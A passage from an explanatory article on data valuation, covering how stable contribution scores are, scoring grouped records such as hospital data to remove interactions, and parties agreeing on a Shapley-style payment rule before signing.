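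A range covers only the kinds of variation that someone measured. A hospital might score 5% plus or minus 1% across seeds but 8% under another method. Naggita and LaChance therefore propose publishing a card describing the scores' intended use, design choices and performance. The card would be more useful if it also included the scores under a few reasonable alternative design choices, so that contributors could see which choices affect their scores.

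### Scoring groups of data

Scores for groups are usually more stable than scores for single examples, though the improvement was small in the experiment by Bouadi and colleagues. Grouping can also remove interactions. In the example of three patient records, the overlap between records 1 and 2 causes the whole residual of 100. If the contract treats those two records as one unit, the unit adds 40 points and record 3 adds 20, whether or not the other is present. A weighted sum then predicts every outcome exactly.

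Grouping the data works only if the interactions are inside the groups. Heidari and colleagues found large residuals even between groups. For example, if two hospitals each hold a copy of the same record, scoring the hospitals separately does not remove the overlap.

### Agreeing on a rule

The parties may not need a true score to set payments, because they can agree on a rule in advance and accept its results. Diehl and Wilson argue that the fairness conditions behind the Shapley value matter in practice only if the people affected agree on how to define and measure the outcomes.

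The two hospitals with copies of the same record could agree to split the credit equally, or to give it to the one that made the diagnosis. They could also agree on how to handle missing data and how many seeds to average over. Seeing the results of several rules on past data before signing would help, since a hospital with many duplicate records could lose most of its income under the wrong rule.
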